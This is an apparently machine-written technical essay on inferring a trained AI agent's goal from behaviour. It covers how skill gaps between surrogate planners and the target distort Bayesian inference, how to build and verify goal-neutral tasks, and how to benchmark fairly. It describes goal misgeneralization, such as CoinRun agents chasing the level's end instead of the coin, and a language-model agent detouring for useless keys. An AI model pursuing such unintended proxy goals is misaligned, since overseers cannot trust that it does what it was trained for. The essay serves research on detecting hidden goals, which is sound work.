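# Measuring the competence gap between surrogate planners and a target AI agent on goal-neutral tasks

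## Why differences in skill can look like differences in goals

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an AI agent pursues from what it does. It is needed because training doesn't settle what the agent's goal is. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives each outcome or step a number, higher for what the intended goal favours, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. If two aims would have earned the same reward throughout training, a perfect training score is consistent with both. Behaviour can show which aim the agent has only in situations where the two would lead it to act differently.

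Interpreting that behaviour requires a theory of how goals become actions. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. A planner is whatever turns a goal into a policy, such as a search program, a trained network or a person's deliberation, and it includes the agent's skill, limits and biases. Observers see only the behaviour that the goal and planner produce together, so if they assume the wrong planner, they can infer the wrong goal even from accurate observations. The target agent is the trained system whose goal is in question, and a surrogate is the stand-in planner that investigators use to predict it. The competence gap is the difference in skill between the two, whichever is more skilled.

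### The coin and the right-hand end

In the best-known case, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The character starts at the left edge of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the result.

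Suppose investigators receive such an agent and know only its training history. They begin by listing two candidate goals, the coin (goal C) and the right-hand end of the level (goal R). Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write these as reward functions. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first gets to the right of the level. The list could include other goals, such as the end wall itself. Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was heading for the wall by making it permeable. The agent kept running through it all 114 times it got there, which is evidence against the wall being its goal.

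The investigators then need a surrogate for each goal. For R, they can train a fresh agent with its reward at the right-hand end. For C, training on more varied levels will produce an agent that reliably goes for coins. In the replication, an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to reach coins anywhere.

The investigators then look for a task on which the two surrogates' predictions differ. Levels with the coin at the end are no use for this, because both surrogates run right. Such levels are goal-neutral, meaning roughly that every candidate goal prescribes the same behaviour. Levels with the coin elsewhere are discriminating: the surrogate for C turns aside for it and the surrogate for R does not. The investigators run the target agent on discriminating levels and revise their belief in each goal by Bayes' rule:

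$$P(G \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(\tau \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of what the target agent did, $P(G)$ is the probability assigned to goal $G$ before seeing the record, and $P(\tau \mid G)$ is the likelihood, the probability that the target would have produced this record if it had goal $G$. We can't observe the target pursuing a goal it doesn't have, so we use the surrogate's probability in place of the target's. Langosco and colleagues give the same rule and mention that the likelihood could come from training a reinforcement-learning agent on each goal, though they call that version intractable. The arithmetic is easy with a coarser record, such as whether the agent got the coin.

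In an invented but realistic example, the surrogate for C gets the coin on 95% of discriminating levels, and the surrogate for R gets it by accident on 55%. The second figure is close to a result from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a policy that cycles blindly through rightward moves collected 55.50% of randomly placed coins. The investigators start with even odds, and the target agent misses the coin on its first level. A miss has probability 0.05 under C and 0.45 under R, so the odds move to 9 to 1 for R. This inference is sound if the two surrogates play about as well as the target agent.

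### A target agent stronger than its surrogates

A coin might sit on a ledge above the starting point, with a monster patrolling the crates that lead up to it. The surrogate for C has learned only one way up, over the crates. The target agent also pursues the coin but is more skilled. It runs right, past the ledge, climbs a tower and makes a long jump back. For most of that run, it looks as if it is heading for the right-hand end.

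Suppose the investigators score the whole path. The surrogate for C would hardly ever take it, so it assigns the path a probability of one in a million. The surrogate for R would have taken the first two thirds of it, so it assigns one in ten thousand. Bayes' rule then gives a 99% probability that the agent's goal is R, even though the agent has just collected the coin. The calculation only compares the candidates with each other, so it can give the same 99% when both have predicted the path badly.

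In a milder case from real data, the standard trained agent of Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, 3.63 percentage points more than the blind policy. Over that many levels, the difference is far too large to be chance. Anyone using the blind policy as the surrogate for R would have to count the extra coins as evidence for C. The researchers' explanation is that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck, so it passed more coins alive. They support this with example levels, including one where the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper comes from a company promoting its own algorithm, and it gives examples where a count would have been better, but the explanation fits what Langosco's group found independently.

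Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a simpler version of the same mistake. In their simulations, an observer infers a person's reward function from the route the person takes across a small grid, but is wrong about which routes were available. When the observer left out available routes, it tended to become overconfident. They point out that the observer can sometimes detect this error, because the person may do something it had ruled out. Detection is seldom possible this way when the surrogate is a trained network, because such networks usually assign every action at least a small probability and so don't rule out routes beyond their skill.

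### A target agent weaker than its surrogates

Now suppose the surrogate for C is close to optimal and the target agent is clumsy. The target pursues the coin, but many coins sit on high ledges, and on 45% of levels its jumps fall short and it continues to the right without the coin. It gets the coin on 55% of levels, the same rate at which the surrogate for R gets it by accident.

With the likelihoods above, each miss multiplies the odds for R by 9, while each hit divides them by only about 1.7. On average, the odds for R roughly double with each level, so after ten levels they typically stand near a thousand to one, even though the agent wanted the coin. Running more levels makes the error worse. If the surrogate for C had been as clumsy as the target, hits and misses would have had the same probabilities under both surrogates, and the ten levels would not have changed the odds.

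Steinhardt and Evans describe this pattern in people. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and puts it off until the last day. After six days of delay, a model that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for a tendency to overweight the present never does. They add that an observer who wrongly believes an agent can perform an action may conclude that the agent values not performing it.

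In the grid simulations of Freedman and colleagues, the worst results came when the routes the observer thought the person had only partly overlapped with the real ones, and the best route was one the observer wrongly thought available. At the extreme, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the observer thinks the person had, so the observer updates towards the opposite reward. But the median loss from a false belief about the options was zero in every class they tried, because the observer's beliefs often did not shift enough to change what it would do.

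An agent's failure need not mislead an observer about its goal if the surrogate can fail in the same way. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search only a limited distance ahead, act on the partial plan, and then plan again. In one maze, an agent trying to get a blue gem wastes its only key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would do the same. The full path helps here because it shows what the agent attempted, which a tally of coins won or lost cannot show, although the full path caused the trouble when the target was stronger than its surrogates.

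Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested what happens when the method assumes the wrong planner. They measured accuracy as how often the true goal ranked first three quarters of the way through the observed path. In a block-stacking domain with five possible words, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when the agents planned with a cruder heuristic than the method assumed. In the maze domain, it rose from 0.73 to 0.90 when the agents planned with a better one. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the agents' behaviour, because very erratic agents are hard to read with any model. The rise makes sense because a good planner often heads more directly for its goal. Greater skill in the target is therefore a problem mainly where it opens routes that resemble the pursuit of a different goal. Accuracy for fully optimal agents was 0.80 in both domains, slightly lower than for matched agents in the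 block domain and slightly higher in the maze.

Allowing for flaws in the planner makes its behavior weaker evidence of its goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences and planning flaws together. They gave their model an agent that ate at a donut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A model without temptation infers a taste for donuts. Their model, which allowed for temptation, put the probability that the agent really preferred the café at 0.59, only slightly better than even.

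### How much a wrong planner can cost

Mathematical work on the question points both ways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove something similar for adversarial cases, in which the real agent deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the data. They also prove a bound for better-behaved ones:

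$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right side, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's real policy $\pi^*$ departs from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ that the agent visits. The constant $c$ comes from the key assumption, strong log-concavity. This roughly means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The assumption can fail even in simple problems, as Hong and colleagues show with a navigation example.

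Neither result covers choosing between two listed goals, and neither gives the size of the error a given surrogate will cause. The bound does suggest that measuring and reducing the mismatch is worthwhile, at least where behaviour changes smoothly with the goal. It also gives more weight to situations the target agent gets into, so a surrogate's poor play in parts of the game that never come up may not matter.

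### Comparing skill where the goal makes no difference

Goal-neutral tasks can reveal differences in skill separately from differences in goals. When the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent pursuing C and an agent pursuing R have the same task, so if the target agent and the surrogates perform differently there, the choice between C and R cannot be the reason. The remedy is to run all of them on such levels, grouped into domains that require the same skills, such as high jumps or timing a run past monsters, and estimate the competence gap in each domain. The surrogates' predictions on discriminating levels are then relied on only as far as the gap allows. If the target agent also fails to reach high ledges when the coin is at the end, a missed coin on a high ledge elsewhere should barely change anyone's belief about its goal. Langosco and colleagues already did part of this. They counted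 deaths and stuck runs on levels where the coin was typically at the end as capability failures, separately from the coins the agent ignored on the altered levels. The remedy adds the surrogates' scores on the same levels.

This approach combines parts from three older fields. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, supplies the Bayesian methods and most of what researchers know about wrong planners. The short list of candidate goals comes from goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) traces the classical form of goal recognition to work by Ramírez and Geffner in 2009 and 2010, in which a planning program checks whether the observed actions fit an optimal plan for each candidate goal. The assumption of optimality has lasted, but *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) drops it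 by learning each goal's policy from demonstrations. Capability testing contributes the practice of scoring skill separately, and a reason to do it domain by domain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they fail at some seemingly simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, so a single overall score could hide a large gap in the one skill that matters.

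No known published study runs the whole procedure on a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Gusmão and colleagues tested such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but as observers guessing someone else's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents themselves and lists what behavioural experiments need to identify a goal even in principle: full observability, perfect generalisation to new environments, an observer free to design those environments, and an agent that maximises its utility optimally. A system with uneven abilities cannot be expected to meet the last condition.

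## Designing and checking goal-neutral tasks

Comparing the target agent with its surrogates on goal-neutral tasks measures skill only if the tasks are neutral. A task is neutral if every candidate goal prescribes the same behaviour, but this definition can mean several things, and the differences matter once agents make mistakes.

### Strict, weak and approximate neutrality

A task is strictly neutral if all the candidate goals rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions do this in a given environment if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states, applied in any order, turn one into the other.

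Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Whether a coin pays 1 or 10, the same policies come out ahead.

Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adjusts the reward for each step by the change in potential:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, a lit room has potential 1, and everywhere else has potential 0. The agent then receives 0.9 for walking in, $-0.1$ for each further step inside, and $-1$ for walking out. If it goes in and comes straight out, it gains 0.9 and a step later loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total is zero. The discounted total is also zero for longer visits, even if the agent never leaves, so the adjustment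 favours no policy over another.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time. One goal gives a reward of 2 for landing and 0 for falling, and another gives 1 for either outcome, so the jump's average reward is 1 under both. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an outcome that cannot happen, so a task is strictly neutral between two goals that differ only in situations that never occur in it.

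Skalse and Abate show that these equivalences carry over to any starting position but are not guaranteed to hold if the dynamics or the discount rate change. If the ledge becomes easier to reach and the jump lands 80% of the time, the jump is worth 1.6 under one goal and still 1 under the other. An agent with a discount rate of 0.5 gains a net 0.4 on every quick visit to the lit room. Investigators who edit a level therefore have to check it again. The discount rate is harder to account for, because it belongs to the target agent's planner and investigators may not know it.

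Weak neutrality requires only that the goals share the same optimal actions in every state. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define something close to this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal (an unintended goal that training might instil) is also optimal for the intended one. This one-way condition suits their question of whether training on a level would discourage the proxy, but a goal-neutral task also needs every optimal policy for the intended goal to be optimal for the proxy. For example, goal A might be to enter a room by either of two equally near doors, and goal B to enter by the left one. Every optimal policy for B is then optimal for A, but an agent with goal A may well use the right-hand door.

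Approximate neutrality puts a number on the damage. Following one goal's best policy may cost at most $\varepsilon$ under any other:

$$V^*_{G}(s) - V^{\pi'}_{G}(s) \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is the most an agent can expect to earn under goal $G$ from state $s$, and the second is what it earns under $G$ by following $\pi'$, a policy optimal for a different candidate goal. The inequality must hold for every pair of goals and every such policy. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the same inequality to define when a robot's policy is nearly aligned with a person's reward function, and requires it in every state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the shortfall from the start of the level. Requiring the inequality in every state is safer here, because weak agents stray from the best path and must be comparable in the states they reach. The rewards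 must first be put on a common scale, such as one on which total earnings lie between 0 and 1, for $\varepsilon$ to be meaningful.

A quick way to show that a task is approximately neutral is to bound the difference between the two reward functions. If they never differ by more than $\delta$ on any step that can occur in the task, no policy's value differs by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so following the wrong goal loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This test is conservative. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, $\delta$ can be no more than 0.00025, and many more tasks will usually qualify if the loss is computed directly.

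### Why shared optimal actions are not enough

Weak neutrality constrains the best actions but not the values of the others. This is a problem because agents don't always take the best actions.

Boltzmann rationality, a common model of an imperfect agent, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent prefers better actions. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and a state has three moves, worth 1, 0.9 and 0 under goal A and 1, 0 and 0 under goal B. The first move is best under both goals, but the agent picks it 62% of the time under A and 99% of the time under B. If the surrogate has goal A and the target has goal B, investigators will record a competence gap of 37 percentage points between two identical planners.

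In their later paper, Skalse and Abate restate the result that shaping and redistribution are the only changes to a reward function that always leave a Boltzmann agent's behaviour unchanged. Even scaling the rewards can change it. For example, multiplying the rewards of goal A by ten makes the agent pick the best move more than 99% of the time. A strictly neutral task therefore still needs its reward functions on a common scale, unless the investigators know that the planners ignore scale.

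Short-sighted planners, like those Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled, cause a different problem. Their plans depend on the goal, so limits on planning can affect one goal more than another. For example, two prizes might lie along the same winding passage, one four steps away and the other twelve. The right moves are the same for both as far as the nearer prize. A planner with a horizon of six steps walks straight to the nearer prize if it wants that one, but if it wants the farther one, its search doesn't reach the prize and it may wander.

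Strict neutrality doesn't fully protect against this. A planner that looks one step ahead would enter the lit room for the 0.9 reward without counting the penalties that follow. The safest tasks are those where the candidate reward functions agree on the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Then no planner, however limited, has a reason to behave differently under different goals.

### Ways to build neutral tasks

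One way to build neutral tasks is to use the opening steps that plans for different goals share. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) studies how to alter an environment so that agents reveal their goals as early as possible, and a task builder can use the same tools to keep goals hidden for longer. The paper introduces worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take before its goal becomes clear. In its example, an airport hall has one entrance and two gates, at the far left and far right. A passenger can walk up to four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

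Solving a single planning problem gives the largest number of steps that shortest routes to two goals can share before they separate. The problem has two imaginary agents, one per goal, who start together, and each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step. This reduction is too small to justify a detour, so both agents still take shortest routes, but among those routes they choose the ones that separate latest.

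This measure overstates neutrality because it counts steps that agents with different goals may share but don't have to. A passenger heading for the left-hand gate, for example, can turn left at once without taking a longer route. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) adds worst-case non-distinctiveness, which counts the opening steps that optimal agents must share whatever their goals. In a grid with the same layout as the airport, worst-case distinctiveness is 4 but worst-case non-distinctiveness is 0. Removing four of the available moves raised the latter to 4, so every optimal agent had to take four steps that didn't reveal its goal. A task builder should aim for high worst-case non-distinctiveness and stop scoring where the routes divide. The shared steps also need to include something difficult, because easy steps, such as walking down an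 empty corridor, reveal little about skill.

A step that every goal requires serves the same purpose. In planning research, a landmark is a fact that must become true on the way to a goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) points out that landmarks common to several candidate goals are less useful for recognising which one an agent has. The same property makes them useful for goal-neutral tasks. If everything that any candidate goal rewards is behind a locked door, the agent must find the key and open the door whichever goal it has.

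The stretch up to such a door is strictly neutral if no candidate goal gives any reward before the doorway, all agents arrive there in the same state, and their behavior afterwards is held fixed. Arriving after $T$ steps is then worth $\gamma^T$ times the value of what follows. Only that value depends on the goal, so the goals differ only by a positive scale factor. A noisy agent may still try harder when the value beyond the door is larger. The argument also fails if one goal requires something extra from the near side, such as a second key, because agents with that goal will make a detour to fetch it.

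The simplest method is to put the objects of all goals in the same place, as CoinRun did by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a maze in which a mouse's intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, reaching it achieves both goals. Training often includes many such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still score well enough in training if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible score.

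Putting the cheese near the corner is not enough to make a task goal-neutral. Suppose the cheese lies one square from the corner in an open room. The corner square has two neighbours, so a mouse heading for the corner can arrive through the other one and never touch the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese can stop there and never reach the corner. Either mouse can miss the entire reward if the task rewards the other goal.

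### A check on every state

In a small environment with known rules, investigators can test for weak neutrality directly.

1. Write each candidate goal as a reward function on a common scale.
2. For each goal, compute $Q^*(s,a)$ for all states and actions. Value iteration does this by updating every state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the numbers settle.
3. In each state, list the actions whose value equals the highest, within a small numerical tolerance. This is the optimal action set, which Brown and colleagues write as $\mathcal{A}_R(s)$.
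4. Keep the states in which the sets are identical for all goals, and score only the moves that agents make there.

The airport example shows how strict this check is. On an open five-by-five grid with the entrance in the middle of the bottom row and the gates in the top corners, the optimal set at the entrance is {up, left} for the left gate and {up, right} for the right gate. These sets overlap but aren't the same, so the entrance fails. Along the left-hand wall the sets are {up} and {up, right}, and along the top row they are {left} and {right}. No square where the agent has a choice passes, even though the grid's worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If walls line both sides of the middle column up to the top row, the column's first four squares pass, because {up} is then the only optimal action for either gate.

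Step 4 has to compare each goal's full set of optimal actions, because one goal's set can contain another's without matching it. Brown and colleagues observe that every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. Its optimal set therefore includes every other goal's optimal actions, but an agent with that reward function could do anything. Even when the sets match, the goal may still influence which action an agent takes if there are several. The score should therefore accept any optimal action, not only the one a surrogate took.

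The same computation supports a stronger test with little extra work. Subtracting the value of the best action in a state from the value of each action there shows how much value each action loses. If each action's loss is the same under every goal in every state, a Boltzmann agent with a fixed $\beta$ will make the same mistakes with the same frequency whichever goal it has. For strict neutrality, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. To compute it, they take the smallest version of each reward function that shaping and redistribution can produce, rescale both to the same length, and halve the distance between them.

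All this requires a list of states and a correct model of what each action does. Nobody has such a list for a video game or a software environment, so investigators have to use simplified models or the surrogates themselves instead.

### The grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026) shows how a real agent behaves in tasks simple enough to check exactly. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six wall densities from 0 (no obstacles) to 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers generated ten random grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in total. The model attempted each grid ten times,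 and an attempt ended if the number of moves reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

The researchers computed optimal moves with a standard search algorithm and scored the share of the model's moves that were optimal. That share fell as the grids grew and as the walls multiplied:

| Grid size | Optimal moves | Wall density | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
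| 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

With no goal in dispute, these are large differences in skill. A surrogate that matched the model on open grids could be far ahead or behind in mazes, so neutral tasks have to match the discriminating tasks in difficulty, or they will measure the wrong gap. The absolute figures also depend on settings such as reasoning effort, which the researchers kept low because the model did not finish reasoning on the hardest grids even with 10,000 tokens.

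They then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve size, wall density and the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, they found no statistically significant difference in any measure, and the effect sizes they list for accuracy and success are about 0.1 at most. A large bias towards one direction would probably have shown up, though a small one is still possible.

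Task builders can use the same changes to turn one verified neutral task into several. Reflecting or rotating the map preserves neutrality if the candidate goals turn with it. "Reach the cheese" meets this condition because the cheese moves with the map, but "go right" keeps its original direction. Swapping start and goal can preserve neutrality only if the candidate goals share a single location, and the new task still needs its own check.

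The last set of experiments put a key on the map. When the model needed the key to open a locked door in its way, it succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this version, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key.

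That 75% has no baseline because the researchers did not run the same grids without a key, so some of those moves might have gone in that direction anyway. They included such a control in another experiment, where two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly half expected of an agent indifferent between the paths. With the key present, 76.0% of its moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs. On identical grids without the key, the figures were 74.3% and 75.5%. With about a hundred pairs of runs, differences of that size could easily be chance, so an effect of the key on performance is less well supported than the preference for the path with the key.

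The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained at length that keys open doors even when there was no door. So the detours may reflect a mistaken belief about the task rather than a preference for keys. Either way, the keys changed what the agent did, even though the designers had made them irrelevant.

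An investigator who assumed that the doorless grids were neutral would have read a score of 97.2% as a slight lack of skill. On the two-path grids, the score would not have shown the preference, because both paths are optimal and the preference affects only which one the model chooses. Every object in a supposedly neutral task therefore needs a reason to be there. Where investigators can't remove an object, they should run matched versions without it and record the score, the direction of mistakes, and the choice between equally good moves.

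All these grids were fully visible. The researchers also tried hiding parts of the map but gave up because the model backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model they tested for comparison, also backtracked and headed for known dead ends. Hidden information also makes it harder to keep a task goal-neutral, since an agent's goal can affect where it looks first.

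### When the planners under test certify the task

When an environment is too large to solve exactly, it is circular to check a task by running the surrogates for all the candidate goals and seeing whether they behave alike. This check assumes that the target will miss any difference between goals that the surrogates miss, but the task is meant to measure the competence gap between the surrogates and the target.

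In the airport hall example from Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, worst-case distinctiveness rises from 4 to 6 if passengers may waste up to two steps. A single barrier reduces it to 0 for optimal passengers but has no effect for these less efficient ones, so three barriers are needed. Less efficient agents can keep their goals ambiguous for longer, so a check that uses them can find overlap where the paths of more competent agents would already have diverged.

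Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, make this dependence explicit by writing the measure as $wcd(w,h)$, where $w$ is the environment and $h$ is a model of the agent. They compute it by finding the agent's path to each goal and counting the identical opening moves. Their method allows for systematically flawed agents, such as ones that overvalue the near future. But if $h$ is the surrogate, the result may not hold for the target agent.

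Suppose a corridor has a loose panel that hides a shortcut to one of the two goals, and opening it takes an unusual sequence of moves. No surrogate finds the panel, so they all walk down the corridor and the task passes the neutrality check. A more skilled target with that goal stops to open the panel. It appears to be making mistakes because its moves are scored against those the surrogates rank highest, so the measured gap has the wrong sign.

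Building the task so that neutrality follows from its rules avoids much of this. If two goals reward exactly the same event, no short cut can separate them, however clever the agent. A necessary step is nearly as safe, provided that it is necessary under the rules of the environment and not just on every route the planners happened to find. Shared openings are the most exposed, and several checks can help with them:

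- Solve a reduced version of the task exactly. Value iteration covers all policies, including ones that no surrogate would find.
- Repeat the comparison with different kinds of planner and growing search budgets. If the goals begin to diverge at the largest budget, the task should go. Pozanco and colleagues' measures also take a bound on how wasteful a plan may be, and loosening it tests the task for agents weaker than the surrogates.
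- Search for a counterexample, by training a policy for one goal and rewarding it for doing badly under another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a related idea in training, where an adversary selects levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible score. Their practical versions did not always find the policies that the theory promises, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence.
- Take the path that the target agent actually followed and add up its reward under each candidate goal. On a common scale, the totals should agree if the goals reward the same events. This needs no planner and is worth doing whenever the target takes a route that no surrogate took.

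### When the true goal is not on the list

Even an exact check covers only the goals that investigators listed. If the target agent pursues an unlisted goal, a task that is neutral for all the candidates may still draw the agent away from it, and the lower score then looks like a lack of skill. In their work on training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues realistically assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal, and investigators studying a finished agent are unlikely to know more. No list can be complete, because any behaviour is optimal for the reward function that is zero everywhere.

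Researchers can add more candidate goals to the list with little effort. Useful additions include reaching each visible object, staying near the start, moving in a fixed direction, avoiding danger, and some randomly generated reward functions. A task that is also neutral for these goals is a better test of skill than one that is neutral for only two. Most tasks won't be neutral for every added goal, and it helps to know the exceptions, because a low score might mean the agent was pursuing one of those goals rather than that it lacked skill.

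The target's mistakes can also point to a missing goal. Lack of skill alone should produce more errors on harder tasks, as it did on the larger and denser grids. Errors that cluster around an object on easy grids need another explanation. Reflecting and rotating the map can rule out some of the possibilities. If the detours move with the object, the object is probably attracting the agent. If they stay on the same side of the screen, the agent is probably biased towards a direction. Removing the object then shows whether the detours stop.

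## Scoring the surrogates and the target agent

Even on tasks that pass these checks, a difference in results between the target agent and a surrogate reflects a difference in skill only if their runs are otherwise identical.

### The benchmark run

Every system attempts the same tasks from the same random seeds, so the monsters in a given level start in the same places for each. Every system also has the same observations, actions, tools, and limits on time, steps and memory. Investigators should fix these conditions and the rule for ending an attempt before the first run. At each step, they record the state, the action and, where they can read them, the probabilities of all available actions.

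One attempt per task is not enough to compare the target with a surrogate reliably. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Success rates computed from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most probable next word. If the success rates of the target and a surrogate each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points with one run per task and 0.7 points with ten.

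Different tooling can produce a large gap between identical systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its task). At its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Investigators who ran the target with one harness and a surrogate with the other could record a gap of about 36 points even if both were the same model.

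Published comparisons contain this mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated contrast, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. TNW, a news site, had printed the contrast itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra also suggest that the harness affects the score.

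Unequal compute is also hard to correct for afterwards. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning effort, so even the direction of the correction would be a guess.

The same resource limits can still affect planners differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent try approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large libraries and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and never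 reach the limit.

Limits should therefore be loose enough that they rarely decide the outcome. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with very loose limits and then chose a setting that did not affect the final scores. But if the discriminating tasks have to run under tight limits, the neutral tasks should have the same ones. A surrogate's search budget is part of its planner, so it may differ from the target's within the shared time limit, but it must be the same on the neutral and discriminating tasks.

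### Five kinds of score

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempts that complete the task | How the agent completed it, and how near the failures came |
| Scaled return | Reward earned, from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best known policy | Which actions earned the reward |
| Share of optimal actions | Share of moves that no other move would beat | The cost of each mistake, and choices between equally good moves |
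| Agreement | Share of decisions on which the surrogate picks the target's action | Whether the action was good, and how probable the surrogate made it |
| Divergence | Difference between the action probabilities of the two systems | Which system is more skilled |

The scaled return is

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

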